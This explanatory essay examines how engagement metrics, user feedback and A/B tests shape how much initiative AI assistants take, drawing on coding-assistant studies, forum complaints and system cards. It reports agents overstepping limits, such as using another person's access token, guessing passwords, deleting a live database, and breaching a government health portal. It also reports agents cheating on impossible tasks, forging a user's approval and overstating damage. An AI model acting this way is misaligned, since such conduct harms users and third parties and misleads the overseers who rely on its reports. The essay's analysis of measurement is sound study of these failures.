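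That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, saying that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who learned this from four employees with access to the company's internal messages, don't mention proactive features as a way to reach the goal. OpenAI had already launched Pulse when Turley sent the message.

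Two months before launching Pulse, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It added that "often, less time in the product is a sign it worked". The company also tracks how often users return, which it says is a sign of usefulness.

This defence is stronger for some kinds of initiative than for others. OpenAI's examples include an agent that books a doctor's appointment or summarises an inbox while the user does something else. A company that wanted to maximise time spent in the app would have little reason to build such an agent, but one that wanted people to return might, since someone whose appointment was booked correctly may come back with another errand. OpenAI itself makes this connection, writing that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want it to do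 more for them and will decide to subscribe. An assistant that finishes work can therefore do well on retention, even though measuring time spent favours one that keeps talking.

OpenAI's statement also describes a proactive message that discourages longer conversations. ChatGPT had begun to interrupt long sessions to ask whether it was a good time for a break. For hard personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, the company wanted ChatGPT to ask questions and help the user think instead of giving an answer. These choices are inconsistent with always maximising engagement. But OpenAI published no figures on how often people leave having done what they came for, which is harder to count than return visits.

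### Why the "code red" complicates the story

Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 postponed work on Pulse, on agents for health and shopping, and on advertising, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. Users could instead expect faster, more reliable answers to a wider range of questions, and more personalisation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also lists autonomous agents among the delayed projects.

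OpenAI was worried about losing users to Google. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that monthly users of Google's Gemini app had risen from 450 million in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen in November. OpenAI moved staff to its ordinary chatbot, so it probably did not think that assistants that speak first or act alone were the quickest way to bring people back. This counts against the idea that pressure for engagement always produces more initiative.

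The delay to Pulse is only weak evidence against the idea that engagement metrics favour assistants that act first, though. OpenAI had launched Pulse only for Pro subscribers, and a feature for a small group could hardly change a total of hundreds of millions of users. The code red was due to last only eight weeks, and Kahn and colleagues write that it delayed agentic systems "to a lesser extent" than advertising and shopping. The company also put off advertising, which it was counting on for revenue, so it could delay a project and still see value in it. The reports describe what managers chose to work on first, which may have had nothing to do with how users reacted to Pulse.

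ChatGPT's overall growth doesn't show whether engagement metrics favour proactive assistants either. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that daily and weekly user numbers continue to reach record levels, and attributes this to a combination of computing power, research, products and revenue. To find out what a proactive feature contributed, OpenAI would have to compare users who had the feature with similar users who didn't.

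### Closing offers and teasers

An assistant can also speak first in a smaller way, by ending an answer with an invitation to continue. A closing offer proposes a next step, such as "Would you like me to add a chart?" A teaser makes the user write again to get something the assistant could have included in its answer, as in "There's one more mistake in your spreadsheet that most people miss. Want to know what it is?"

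Metrics that count messages reward both speaking first and acting first, but they can favour offering to do something over doing it. Suppose 100 people each send two messages. If the assistant adds a chart without asking, the total stays at 200. If it offers the chart and 30 people reply yes, the total rises to 230. A company that selects versions by messages per conversation will prefer the second assistant, although the first finished more work. Showing a code suggestion in two halves to raise its acceptance rate is a similar trick.

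Some offers are still worth making. Not everyone wants a chart, so asking is better than adding charts unprompted. An offer is easier to ignore than an unwanted change is to undo. A teaser is harder to defend, because the user would clearly want to hear about the mistake.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how people reacted to offers from a proactive programming assistant. When a participant finished a block of code, the assistant often just acknowledged it and asked whether they needed further help. Participants ignored around half of its messages at these points. Yet one participant called it "perfect" that the assistant always asked whether to do something for them. An average response rate would not show this difference between participants.

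User signals don't always encourage such offers. HH did too much to keep the conversation going, but when Meta trained a model on heart reactions, the number of closing questions fell by roughly half.

### What happened when programming assistants spoke first

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment that best shows how much depends on the choice of metric. Each of 65 students spent 20 minutes coding with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. All the assistants used GPT-4o.

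In the main proactive version, the assistant offered up to three suggestions when the student had been idle for five seconds, and waited at least 20 seconds before offering more. It also offered help immediately when a program produced an error. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could expand. A second version added a preview of how the suggestion would change the code. A third offered up to five suggestions at a time and waited only five seconds before offering more.

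| Proactive version | Change in test cases passed | Share who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | +18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | +12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | +11.6% | 47% |

All three versions helped students pass more of the tests that checked their code. The frequent version helped about as much as the one with previews, but fewer than half of the students preferred it to ordinary chat, and several called it distracting or annoying. A company that measured only completed work would see little reason to avoid the frequent version.

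The clicks are even more misleading, because students expanded more suggestions per task in the frequent version than in the less frequent one (9.5 versus 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 versus 3.1). A company's choice between the two would therefore depend on which of these clicks it counted. The differences in clicks weren't statistically significant, although the difference in preference was, so the clicks only illustrate the risk. The frequent version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the other assistants' suggestions, so timing may not have been the only cause.

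Students rarely told the assistant directly that they disliked a suggestion. They could press "accept" to add a suggestion to the chat or "delete" to remove it, and across all versions they accepted 69 and deleted six. Counting only those clicks gives 92% approval, but students probably left most unwanted suggestions on the screen without pressing either button.

The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from speaking first, because the ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the student's code. One student said the chat assistant was pretty useless for that reason. An assistant that could see the code but waited for questions might have helped just as much. A test of initiative alone would need to give both assistants the same information.

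Pu and colleagues compared three versions of an assistant based on GPT-4 by having 18 computer science students write three small programs in the same editor. One version only responded to requests and comments in the code. Another could also send messages or edit the code unasked. The third, Codellaborator, also showed the assistant's cursor and let conversations stay attached to particular lines, so that students could see what it was doing.

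The two proactive versions spoke or acted first 398 times. Students engaged with 53.3% of these interventions, for example by adopting a change or replying, and ignored or didn't notice 34.7%. The other 12.1% were disruptions, in which the student stopped to look at what the assistant had done, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it.

However, the students' completion times did not differ significantly between versions. They completed 50 of the 54 tasks, in an average of just under 17 minutes. They took in each response from the proactive assistants faster, in about 19 or 20 seconds instead of 34.5. With only 18 students, the study could have missed a moderate saving in total time.

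The students also found the proactive versions more disruptive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at an average of 1.56 for the version that waited for requests, 4.61 for the proactive version without visual cues, and 3.78 for Codellaborator. Codellaborator's visible cursor may have made it less disruptive, but the difference between the two proactive versions could be due to chance. An engagement rate above 50% came with much more disruption.

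### How timing changes acceptance

A suggestion interrupts less when the user has just finished something, because people usually have less to hold in their heads then. Pu and colleagues found that students engaged most often after changing several lines (73.1%), and engaged with two-thirds of interventions after running their program.

Inactivity is a less reliable sign that someone is free. Pu and colleagues' assistant sometimes offered help when a student had stopped typing, but students said they were often thinking hard at those times. They preferred to try on their own and ask for help if they got stuck. Chen and colleagues' assistant also used pauses as a cue, but most students liked its two calmer versions, possibly because a collapsed one-line summary is easier to ignore than an assistant that starts editing the code.

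People's actions can be misleading in other ways. Pu and colleagues' assistant responded when a student wrote a comment in the code, and students engaged with 69.2% of these responses, which was among the highest engagement rates. But the comments also triggered many unwanted interruptions. Some students had written them as notes to themselves and were surprised when the assistant treated them as instructions.

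In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of AI suggestions during developers' ordinary work. They built a proactive feature for Fleet, a JetBrains code editor. Fifteen professional developers completed the study, using the feature on their own projects over five working days. It offered suggestions on code quality at three points: after an unclear request to the AI, after the developer rejected an AI edit, and after a commit.

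| When the offer appeared | Offers | Developer opened it | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | – |
| After an unclear request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a rejected edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers opened 52% of the offers that followed a commit, when they had finished a piece of work. One developer said they were still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code at that point. Developers dismissed most offers that came after they had rejected an edit, and one said these felt "like advertisement".

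Timing probably explains part of the gap between 52% and 31%, but the offers differed too. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the developer's finished work, whereas after a rejected edit it offered more help with something it had just got wrong. A better test would make the same offer at randomly chosen moments. The sample was also small, with offers from only 18 machines, so one or two impatient developers could have had a large effect.

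Whether a company would keep the offers after rejected edits depends on how it weighs openings against dismissals. Developers opened about 12 of the 39 offers and dismissed about 24. If the company counts only openings, the trigger scores 12. If each opening adds 0.75 and each dismissal subtracts 0.25, the weights that Cursor gave Tab for accepted and rejected suggestions, it scores 9 − 6 = 3. If openings and dismissals have equal weight, the score is negative and the company would drop the offers.

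Developers could also open an offer without finding it useful, and the company would still have counted a click. In the final survey, 66% of the developers said the feature helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. One developer complained that the assistant had summarised the developer's own changes and presented them as suggestions.

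Kuo and colleagues also found that developers responded to suggestions faster when the assistant had started the conversation, taking an average of 45 seconds compared with 101. They suggest that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. But the proactive suggestions were more often patches that the developer could apply directly. Example snippets made up 15% of them, compared with 42% of the suggestions in conversations the developer had started. The measurement also leaves out time spent on suggestions that the developer neither accepted nor copied.

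The share of offers that developers opened stayed fairly stable over the study's five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the offers after commits remained useful. But over the same period, the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. If the people who disliked the feature stopped using it first, the opening rate among those who stayed could remain steady or even rise. For example, if ten users open 80% of offers and another ten open 20%, the average is 50%. If six of the second group leave, the average rises to about 63%, although the feature has lost 30% of its users.

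We don't know whether this happened in the JetBrains study. Participants could spread their five days over ten, and some may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Kuo and colleagues point out that eight of the 18 continued to use the feature after the required period. The study had no comparison group using Fleet without the feature, so we can't tell from the figures whether the offers kept people or drove them away.

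Developers also disagreed about how proactive the assistant should be. One wanted it to review every commit automatically. Another wanted it to open the chat after a failed edit without asking, but found it annoying to dismiss unnecessary suggestions. The frequency that works best on average would therefore suit some people badly. The students in Chen and colleagues' study also asked for a way to adjust how often suggestions appeared or turn them off.

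Horvitz found that people spent longer on long emails before they were ready to schedule anything, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. It could also adjust the delay to match how long a particular user took. Kuo and colleagues similarly propose using reinforcement learning to train an assistant when to interrupt, based on whether users open or dismiss its offers. An assistant trained this way could learn to stay quiet, but only if the reward also penalised it when people ignored its offers or switched it off.

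## When do users push for less initiative?

Users push for less initiative when they see an unwanted action soon after it happens and have to deal with the consequences themselves. The programmers who dismissed badly timed suggestions lost only a few seconds. Coding agents that change more than the user asked for cause more trouble, and in 2025 users complained that these agents did too much, the opposite of the complaint that GPT-4 was "lazy".

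### Too much help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Soon after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, programmers using it in Cursor complained on Cursor's forum that it did more than they asked. In the thread *Claude 3.7 overzealous and overstepping its bounds*, one user described asking it to remove unused styling from a page that already looked right. The model removed the styling, but it also added replacements of its own and broke the page. When the same user asked it to check the day's tasks in a database, it started doing them.

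The users who complained wanted the assistant to finish the work they requested without adding to it. One user in *Claude 3.7 vs. 3.5 in Cursor* had always liked Claude's eagerness to get to work, because OpenAI's o3-mini had to be coaxed into editing code at all. But in the new model, that eagerness seemed "dialled up to eleven". In the opening post of *3.7 Sonnet way too good, way too bad*, a user called the model one of the best for code quality and objected only that it did far more than requested.

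We can't tell from forum posts how common the problem was, and one reader of *Claude 3.7 is bad in cursor agent* saw no difference between versions 3.5 and 3.7. Users also disagreed about the cause. The title of another thread, *Who is the over-zealous actor*, leaves open whether the model or a recent version of Cursor was to blame. One user blamed vague prompts and warned that restrictions in Cursor's system prompt would worsen the results for people who wrote good prompts. But two users had already written rules against unwanted changes and found that the model often ignored them.

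### What Anthropic measured in later models

In its May 2025 *Claude 4* announcement, Anthropic reported that the two new models were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on agentic tasks particularly prone to them. A model that takes a shortcut, such as writing the expected answer into its code to pass a test, does too little, whereas the complaints were about models doing too much, such as redesigning a page.

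Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (February 2026) reports that users in early Claude Code tests preferred the new model to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time, and to the larger Opus 4.5 59% of the time. They rated it significantly less prone than Opus 4.5 to both "laziness" and overengineering, so a model can get better at finishing work while adding less to it. Anthropic cites these users' ratings as evidence that the model had improved, but the ratings don't show that users' complaints shaped its training.

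Anthropic credits feedback on Opus 4.6, released the same month, for new tests but not for new training. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, describes "overly agentic" behaviour as taking unapproved actions to solve problems in ways the user did not intend. Anthropic developed tests for this after early reports about Opus 4.6. When asked to open a pull request without being logged in to GitHub, the model found and used an access token that it knew belonged to someone else. In another case, it shut down all of a user's processes on the system to stop one that it thought was broken. A few outside customers who tried early versions also reported "thoroughness and resourcefulness" that was sometimes unwanted.

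One of the new tests has over a hundred realistic coding scenarios, such as a request that would overwrite a teammate's work. Opus 4.5 graded each session from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including whether the agent followed the user's intent and avoided destructive actions. Opus 4.6 did modestly better than its predecessor on most of these qualities, but it sometimes spent too long exploring a project before making a simple change.

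The other test covers computer use, where the model operates programs through windows and buttons. Anthropic changed the environments to make the task impossible, then counted how often the model worked around the obstacle without asking. Opus 4.6 did so more often than earlier models. When asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. It also created a project and an issue when asked to label an issue in a project that didn't exist.

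Instructions also worked less well here. On a separate set of impossible coding tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated 50% of the time with minimal instructions and 23% when the prompt told it to report the problem instead. In computer use, unlike earlier models, it kept finding workarounds even when the system prompt discouraged them.

Destructive actions became rarer in the same period. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's later findings, reports that the failure rate on Anthropic's test for such actions fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 was therefore much less destructive than Opus 4.5, but it was also more inclined to invent a way round an obstacle. A company that reported only one of these measures could present the same release as either more or less restrained than its predecessor.

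Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports on "reckless tool-use". The term covers consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and could have side effects that are hard to reverse. To measure it, one model plays out about 4,100 simulated situations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. Some situations continue real sessions in which a model had behaved recklessly. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less than earlier models did, but was slightly more prone than Opus 5 to act without a required approval.

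Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and made up a quotation from the user.

Some of the overreach came from training that involved no user reactions. A few of Anthropic's computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, and rewarded it for getting in anyway, for example by guessing a common one. The habit spread, and in a later test with login screens, every Claude model then in production looked for credentials in every task. Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use environments either rewarded such workarounds or made them possible, and temporarily removed these environments from future training. It says it discovered the problem through its own monitoring and manual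 review.

### Similar complaints about other companies' tools

The clearest comparable case outside Anthropic is GitHub's decision to show fewer of Copilot's next edit suggestions after users complained. Cursor's Tab also began showing fewer suggestions. In both products, unwanted suggestions appear in the line the programmer is working on, where they are hard to miss.

OpenAI's Codex has drawn complaints much like those about Sonnet 3.7. In the discussion *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, one user said they had asked Codex to prepare a site for translation. They were happy with that work, but Codex had also rewritten the text and layout of every page. Another commenter mostly agreed that models do too much, but added that they sometimes miss wider changes a job needs.

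### Why OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's router

Users can also push back when an assistant takes too long to answer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT included a router, software that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. Choosing the slower model was initiative only in a loose sense, since it changed nothing in the user's files, but it made users wait even if they hadn't asked for the extra effort.

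The router had a large effect on how much reasoning people got. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that, according to figures Altman gave shortly after the launch, the share of people using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Altman also wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that the router's switching had broken for part of a day soon after the launch and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

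In December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users to a reasoning model if they were on the free plan or Go, a low-priced subscription. After that, they got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model from a menu. Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes the release note, which said the aim was "to maximise choice". OpenAI told WIRED that it was responding to feedback about what these users preferred. But a source familiar with the situation said that the router, the system that did the switching, had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question.

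The size of that fall isn't public, and the account comes from one unnamed person. OpenAI also had a financial motive, since reasoning models are more expensive to run. The reported mechanism is still plausible, because everyone notices a wait but few people can tell whether the answer got better. Suppose the slower model adds 90 seconds and is right 90% of the time instead of 80%, and a wrong answer eventually wastes 20 minutes of the user's time. The slower model then saves an average of two minutes per question, more than the 90-second wait. If users recognise only a quarter of wrong answers before they decide whether to come back, they notice a saving of only 30 seconds, and the router seems to waste their time.

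Users may be right to prefer the fast model for simple questions, since both models will often give the same answer and the reasoning model just takes longer. For hard questions, the menu doesn't fully replace the router. Hardly any free users chose reasoning before the router did it for them, so most will probably stay with the fast model whatever they ask.

Programmers can more easily notice when an assistant does too little. In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about the quality of Claude Code to several changes, including a different default amount of reasoning and an instruction to be less wordy. The instruction, combined with other prompt changes, had made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. But the company had at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

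### Who sees the cost, and when

Whether user signals discourage excess initiative depends on how much of its cost reaches the person giving the signal. Suppose an assistant that repairs a spreadsheet total also tidies the other sheets. The tidying saves four minutes on average and causes damage that takes ten minutes to repair, so users would be better off without it. What a company can learn from their reactions is closer to

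apparent value = 4 − 10 × n × b

where n is the share of the damage that the user notices before reacting, and b is the share that falls on the user instead of someone else. If the user notices everything and makes all the repairs, the result is −6, and ratings or kept edits will discourage the tidying. If the user notices half in time and colleagues do 40% of the repairs, it is 4 − 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, and the same signals will encourage it. The sign changes when n × b is 0.4. A company can raise n by waiting longer before it counts a reaction, but that does nothing about damage to other people.

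The broken page, the unwanted suggestions and the slow answers all fit this condition, since the user noticed the problem at once and was the one affected. The borrowed access token is a contrasting case that also fits, because the person who wanted a pull request would have got one, while any risk fell on the token's owner.

Anthropic's analysis of ordinary chats is also consistent with this. For the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic took conversations from its website and app that users had rated or its harm classifiers had flagged, and grouped the most frequent serious problems into seven types. These include invented facts, inflated praise and false claims of finished work. They don't include unapproved actions, which Anthropic's staff repeatedly reported when they used the model for engineering. This difference is only weak evidence, because the list isn't exhaustive and an assistant in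 a chat window has fewer chances to act without approval.

Sonnet 4.6 may be another example. Claude Code users preferred it, but ITdaily's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.6 with improved coding performance* reports that it was sometimes less cautious than its predecessor when operating a graphical interface. People who judged the model by the code it wrote had no reason to rate it lower for this.

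Other cases fit less well. One Cursor user noticed unwanted changes only after a couple of commits, but still complained after spending 40 minutes on repairs. Users can still complain after a delay, but the complaint may no longer be linked to the edit that caused it. If Cursor had checked those edits before the user noticed them, it would have counted them as kept.

Users who notice the drawbacks of too much initiative don't always leave, either. One user, in the "way too good, way too bad" post, was annoyed by Sonnet 3.7 but still rated its code among the best. A retention metric would record that the user stayed, but not the annoyance. Pressure from users also doesn't always succeed. Over a year after the complaints about Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic still listed over-engineering and poor judgement of a task's scope among the limitations of Opus 5, according to thezvi's discussion of the model's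 biology results in *Claude Opus 5*.

The condition also doesn't cover what a developer does without prompting from users. Anthropic looks for forged approvals and borrowed credentials because its staff and monitoring found them, whether or not any customer would have noticed. This work can restrain a model where user signals don't, but not completely. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive.

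## Why do A/B tests give too little weight to rare, severe failures?

An A/B test compares averages, and a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions hardly changes an average, even if somebody loses a month's work. A company can partly make up for this by running a larger test, but that doesn't help if the failure is discovered after the test ends, harms someone who isn't a user, or never appears in the company's records. An assistant that acts without being asked can easily cause such failures.

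### How large would the test have to be?

Suppose a company has built a more autonomous version of its assistant. The new version completes 61% of tasks, up from 60%, but causes two severe failures, such as deleted databases, per 100,000 sessions instead of one. The company doesn't know these rates yet, so it runs an A/B test.

The size of the test depends on two choices. At a significance level of 5%, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time when the versions are really the same. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, and companies often aim for 80%. The number of sessions needed in each arm is then about

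n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates for the old and new versions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, and their sum squared is 7.84. The part in square brackets measures how much sessions vary.

For task completion, the bracketed term is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.4779 and the squared difference is 0.0001, which gives 7.84 × 4,779, or about 37,500 sessions per arm. For severe failures, the bracketed term is about 0.00003 and the squared difference is 0.0000000001, which gives 7.84 × 300,000, or about 2.35 million sessions per arm. The company therefore needs about 63 times as much data to detect a doubling of severe failures as to detect a one-percentage-point rise in task completion.

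If the company stops at 37,500 sessions per arm, it should expect 0.75 severe failures from the new version, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−0.75), or 47%. The new version will have more failures than the old one in only about 41% of such tests. The two will tie in 42%, and the old version will have more in the other 17%. Even if the old version had no failures, the new one would need six for the difference to be statistically significant, and the chance of six or more is roughly one in 8,000.

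Even a test with no failures can't rule out a much higher failure rate. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is about e^(−rn), which falls to about 5% when rn is 3. So after n sessions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n (the "rule of three"). For 37,500 sessions, that is 8 per 100,000, or eight times the old version's rate.

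Whether the company should release the new version depends on how bad the failures are. Per 100,000 sessions, the new version adds 1,000 completed tasks and one severe failure, so it is a net loss if a severe failure does more harm than 1,000 completed tasks do good. If each completed task saves ten minutes, the extra 1,000 save about 167 hours. A deleted database that keeps five people busy for a 40-hour week takes up 200 hours, so failures like that would make the new version a net loss. If the typical failure took up only 20 hours, the new version would be a clear improvement despite having twice as many severe failures.

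### Why companies run tests that are too small for this

Companies have sensible reasons for relying on metrics that miss rare failures. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), a practical guide to A/B testing, advises companies to choose metrics that they can measure during the experiment and that respond to product changes quickly and clearly enough to be useful. Task completion meets these conditions. Database deletions are too rare for their count to respond clearly, and some users won't discover them until the experiment is over.

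Kohavi and colleagues suggest that a company with several metrics combine them, if possible, into an overall evaluation criterion, a single score that it believes will affect its long-term goals. This prevents a team from picking whichever metric makes its idea look best. But a score made up of short-term metrics will miss the same failures that those metrics miss.

Small tests can also be the best way to find good ideas. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, studied how a company should divide limited test traffic among possible improvements. If most of its gains come from rare, very successful ideas, the company should try more ideas in smaller tests, because a very large gain shows up even in a small sample. A few large, precise tests are better when most gains come from typical ideas. Data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had extremely fat tails, meaning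 that extreme values were much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

With 4.7 million sessions, the company in the example could run one test large enough to detect the extra failures, or about 63 tests of the smaller size. If its ideas vary as much as Bing's, it will probably find more valuable improvements by running the 63 tests.

Azevedo and colleagues studied the tails of the distribution of effects across ideas, which include rare large gains as well as losses. A small test will usually reveal an idea that makes the product much better or much worse for the average user. The deleted databases, however, happen to a few users of a version that is slightly better for almost everyone else. A company that runs many small tests can therefore be good at finding good ideas and still release one version after another with a slightly higher rate of disasters.

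### What a larger sample doesn't fix

The largest companies could easily collect 2.35 million sessions per arm. ChatGPT users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so 4.7 million sessions across two arms, at ten messages each, would be less than 2% of a day's traffic. For these companies, finding out that a failure has happened is the harder problem.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Tom's Hardware reports that he seemed positive about the agent at the end of the eighth day. On the ninth day, he discovered that it had deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes. If Replit had asked him for a rating on the eighth evening, he would probably have given a good one, and a measure of daily return would have counted him as coming back the next day.

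A test misses failures that users discover only after it ends. If half are discovered that late, the measured rates are halved, and the company needs twice as many sessions to count the same number of failures. But a larger sample can't correct for a delay that is longer for one version than for the other. Suppose the old version has 1 severe failure per 100,000 sessions and the new version has 2. If users discover 80% of the old version's failures during the test but only 40% of the new version's, because they check its work less often, both versions appear to have 0.8 per 100,000.

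Missing telemetry can hide a difference in the same way. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi and colleagues' guide, explains that companies compute their metrics from the interactions they monitor and log. If the log shows only that a command ran successfully, deleting the right file and deleting the wrong one look the same. The agent's own account may also be inaccurate. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data manually, so the agent had overstated the damage.

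Harm to people outside the test is even harder to count. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model was trying to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in different parts of Victoria, Australia. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, it couldn't get the data by the normal route, so it exploited a vulnerability in a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

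OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation, so no customer could rate it. But a customer who had asked for the same figures might well have been pleased to get them. The risk fell on Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and an A/B test of an assistant doesn't include the owners of the websites the assistant visits.

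The agency didn't know about the breach. OpenAI learnt of it in August and emailed the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might not have been discovered without that email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also look into why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

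These incidents show what user metrics can miss, but they don't show that a dangerous version passed an A/B test. The Medicare breach didn't happen during a product test, and the accounts of Lemkin's case don't mention one.

Harm can also spread from one arm of a test to the other. Suppose ten people share a database, five of them use the new version of an agent, and one of those five agents deletes the database. All ten people lose a week of work. The average loss is the same in both arms, so the new version looks no worse than the old one.

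Sometimes the company records a severe failure but reduces its weight in the analysis. Analysts often cap extreme values so that a few unusual users don't dominate an average. Suppose the company measures how long people spend repairing the assistant's mistakes and counts at most 60 minutes per session. A failure that takes 20,000 minutes to repair cancels out the benefit of 2,000 tasks that each save ten minutes, but with the cap it cancels out only six. A larger sample would estimate the capped average more precisely, but that average would still understate the harm from severe failures.

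The sample-size formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but some failures affect many users at once. Suppose a popular accounting service changes its file format on one day of the year, and the new version of the assistant then corrupts every ledger it updates. A one-week test has about a 2% chance of including that day, however many sessions it covers, so a company needs to test on more days to learn about failures like this.

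### Do the remedies work?

Companies can measure the danger in other ways, and some need far fewer sessions. The table applies the same formula to several measures. The rates for near misses and staged situations are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Sessions needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 60% | 61% | 37,500 |
| Severe failures | 1 per 100,000 | 2 per 100,000 | 2.35 million |
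| Severity-weighted score | 0.58 | 0.57 | 9.4 million |
| Near misses | 100 per 100,000 | 200 per 100,000 | 23,500 |
| Severe failures in staged dangerous situations | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse if a tested change is to be released. *A dirty dozen* (Acolyer, 2017), a summary of research from Microsoft, explains that the company keeps guardrail metrics separate from the ones that decide whether a change succeeded. Guardrails work well for frequent harms, such as crashes or slow pages. For rare, severe failures, their effectiveness depends on whether a company requires proof of harm to block a release or proof of safety to approve it. If it blocks a release only after a statistically significant increase in these failures, the guardrail will almost never stop the new version in a test of 37,500 sessions.

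The company could instead require evidence that the failure rate is below a limit. By the rule of three, it would need 150,000 sessions without a failure to show that the rate is under 2 per 100,000. The new version would pass this test only 5% of the time. But the old version, which fails half as often, would still be rejected 78% of the time. A company with a strict limit must therefore accept long tests or reject many safe releases.

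A severity-weighted score puts benefits and harms on one scale. Suppose the company gives each completed task one point and subtracts 2,000 for each severe failure. The old version then averages 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 and the new one 0.61 − 0.04 = 0.57, so the score correctly ranks the old version higher. But the score is very noisy. In an arm of 37,500 sessions, one severe failure lowers the average by about 0.053, more than five times the gain from completed tasks, so the test result would depend mostly on whether one session happened to go wrong.

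People also have to agree on the weight. At 500 points per failure, the new version wins, and at 2,000 it loses. Similarly, according to the 2024 paper *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, designing an overall evaluation criterion generally takes prolonged research and strong agreement within the organisation, and one criterion may not be enough for a large company. Severity weights are therefore more useful when the company estimates the failure rate some other way, then uses the weights to decide whether the extra completed tasks outweigh the failures.

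One way to estimate the rate of severe failures is to count near misses, which are events that could have led to a severe failure but didn't, such as an attempted deletion that a sandbox blocked. If near misses are 100 times as common as failures and double when failures do, the company can detect the increase with 23,500 sessions per arm, fewer than it needs to detect a change in task completion. Companies that use automatic review already have suitable data in the actions that the reviewer refuses.

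Near misses can stand in for severe failures only if the two rise together. One version of an agent might make more risky attempts but always stop when blocked, while another might be blocked less often because it has learned to go around the blocks. It is therefore also worth counting what the agent does after a refusal. Albanese said the Medicare portal had repeatedly refused OpenAI's agent, so a record of agents that continued after being refused access could have flagged the session before anyone knew which files the agent had opened.

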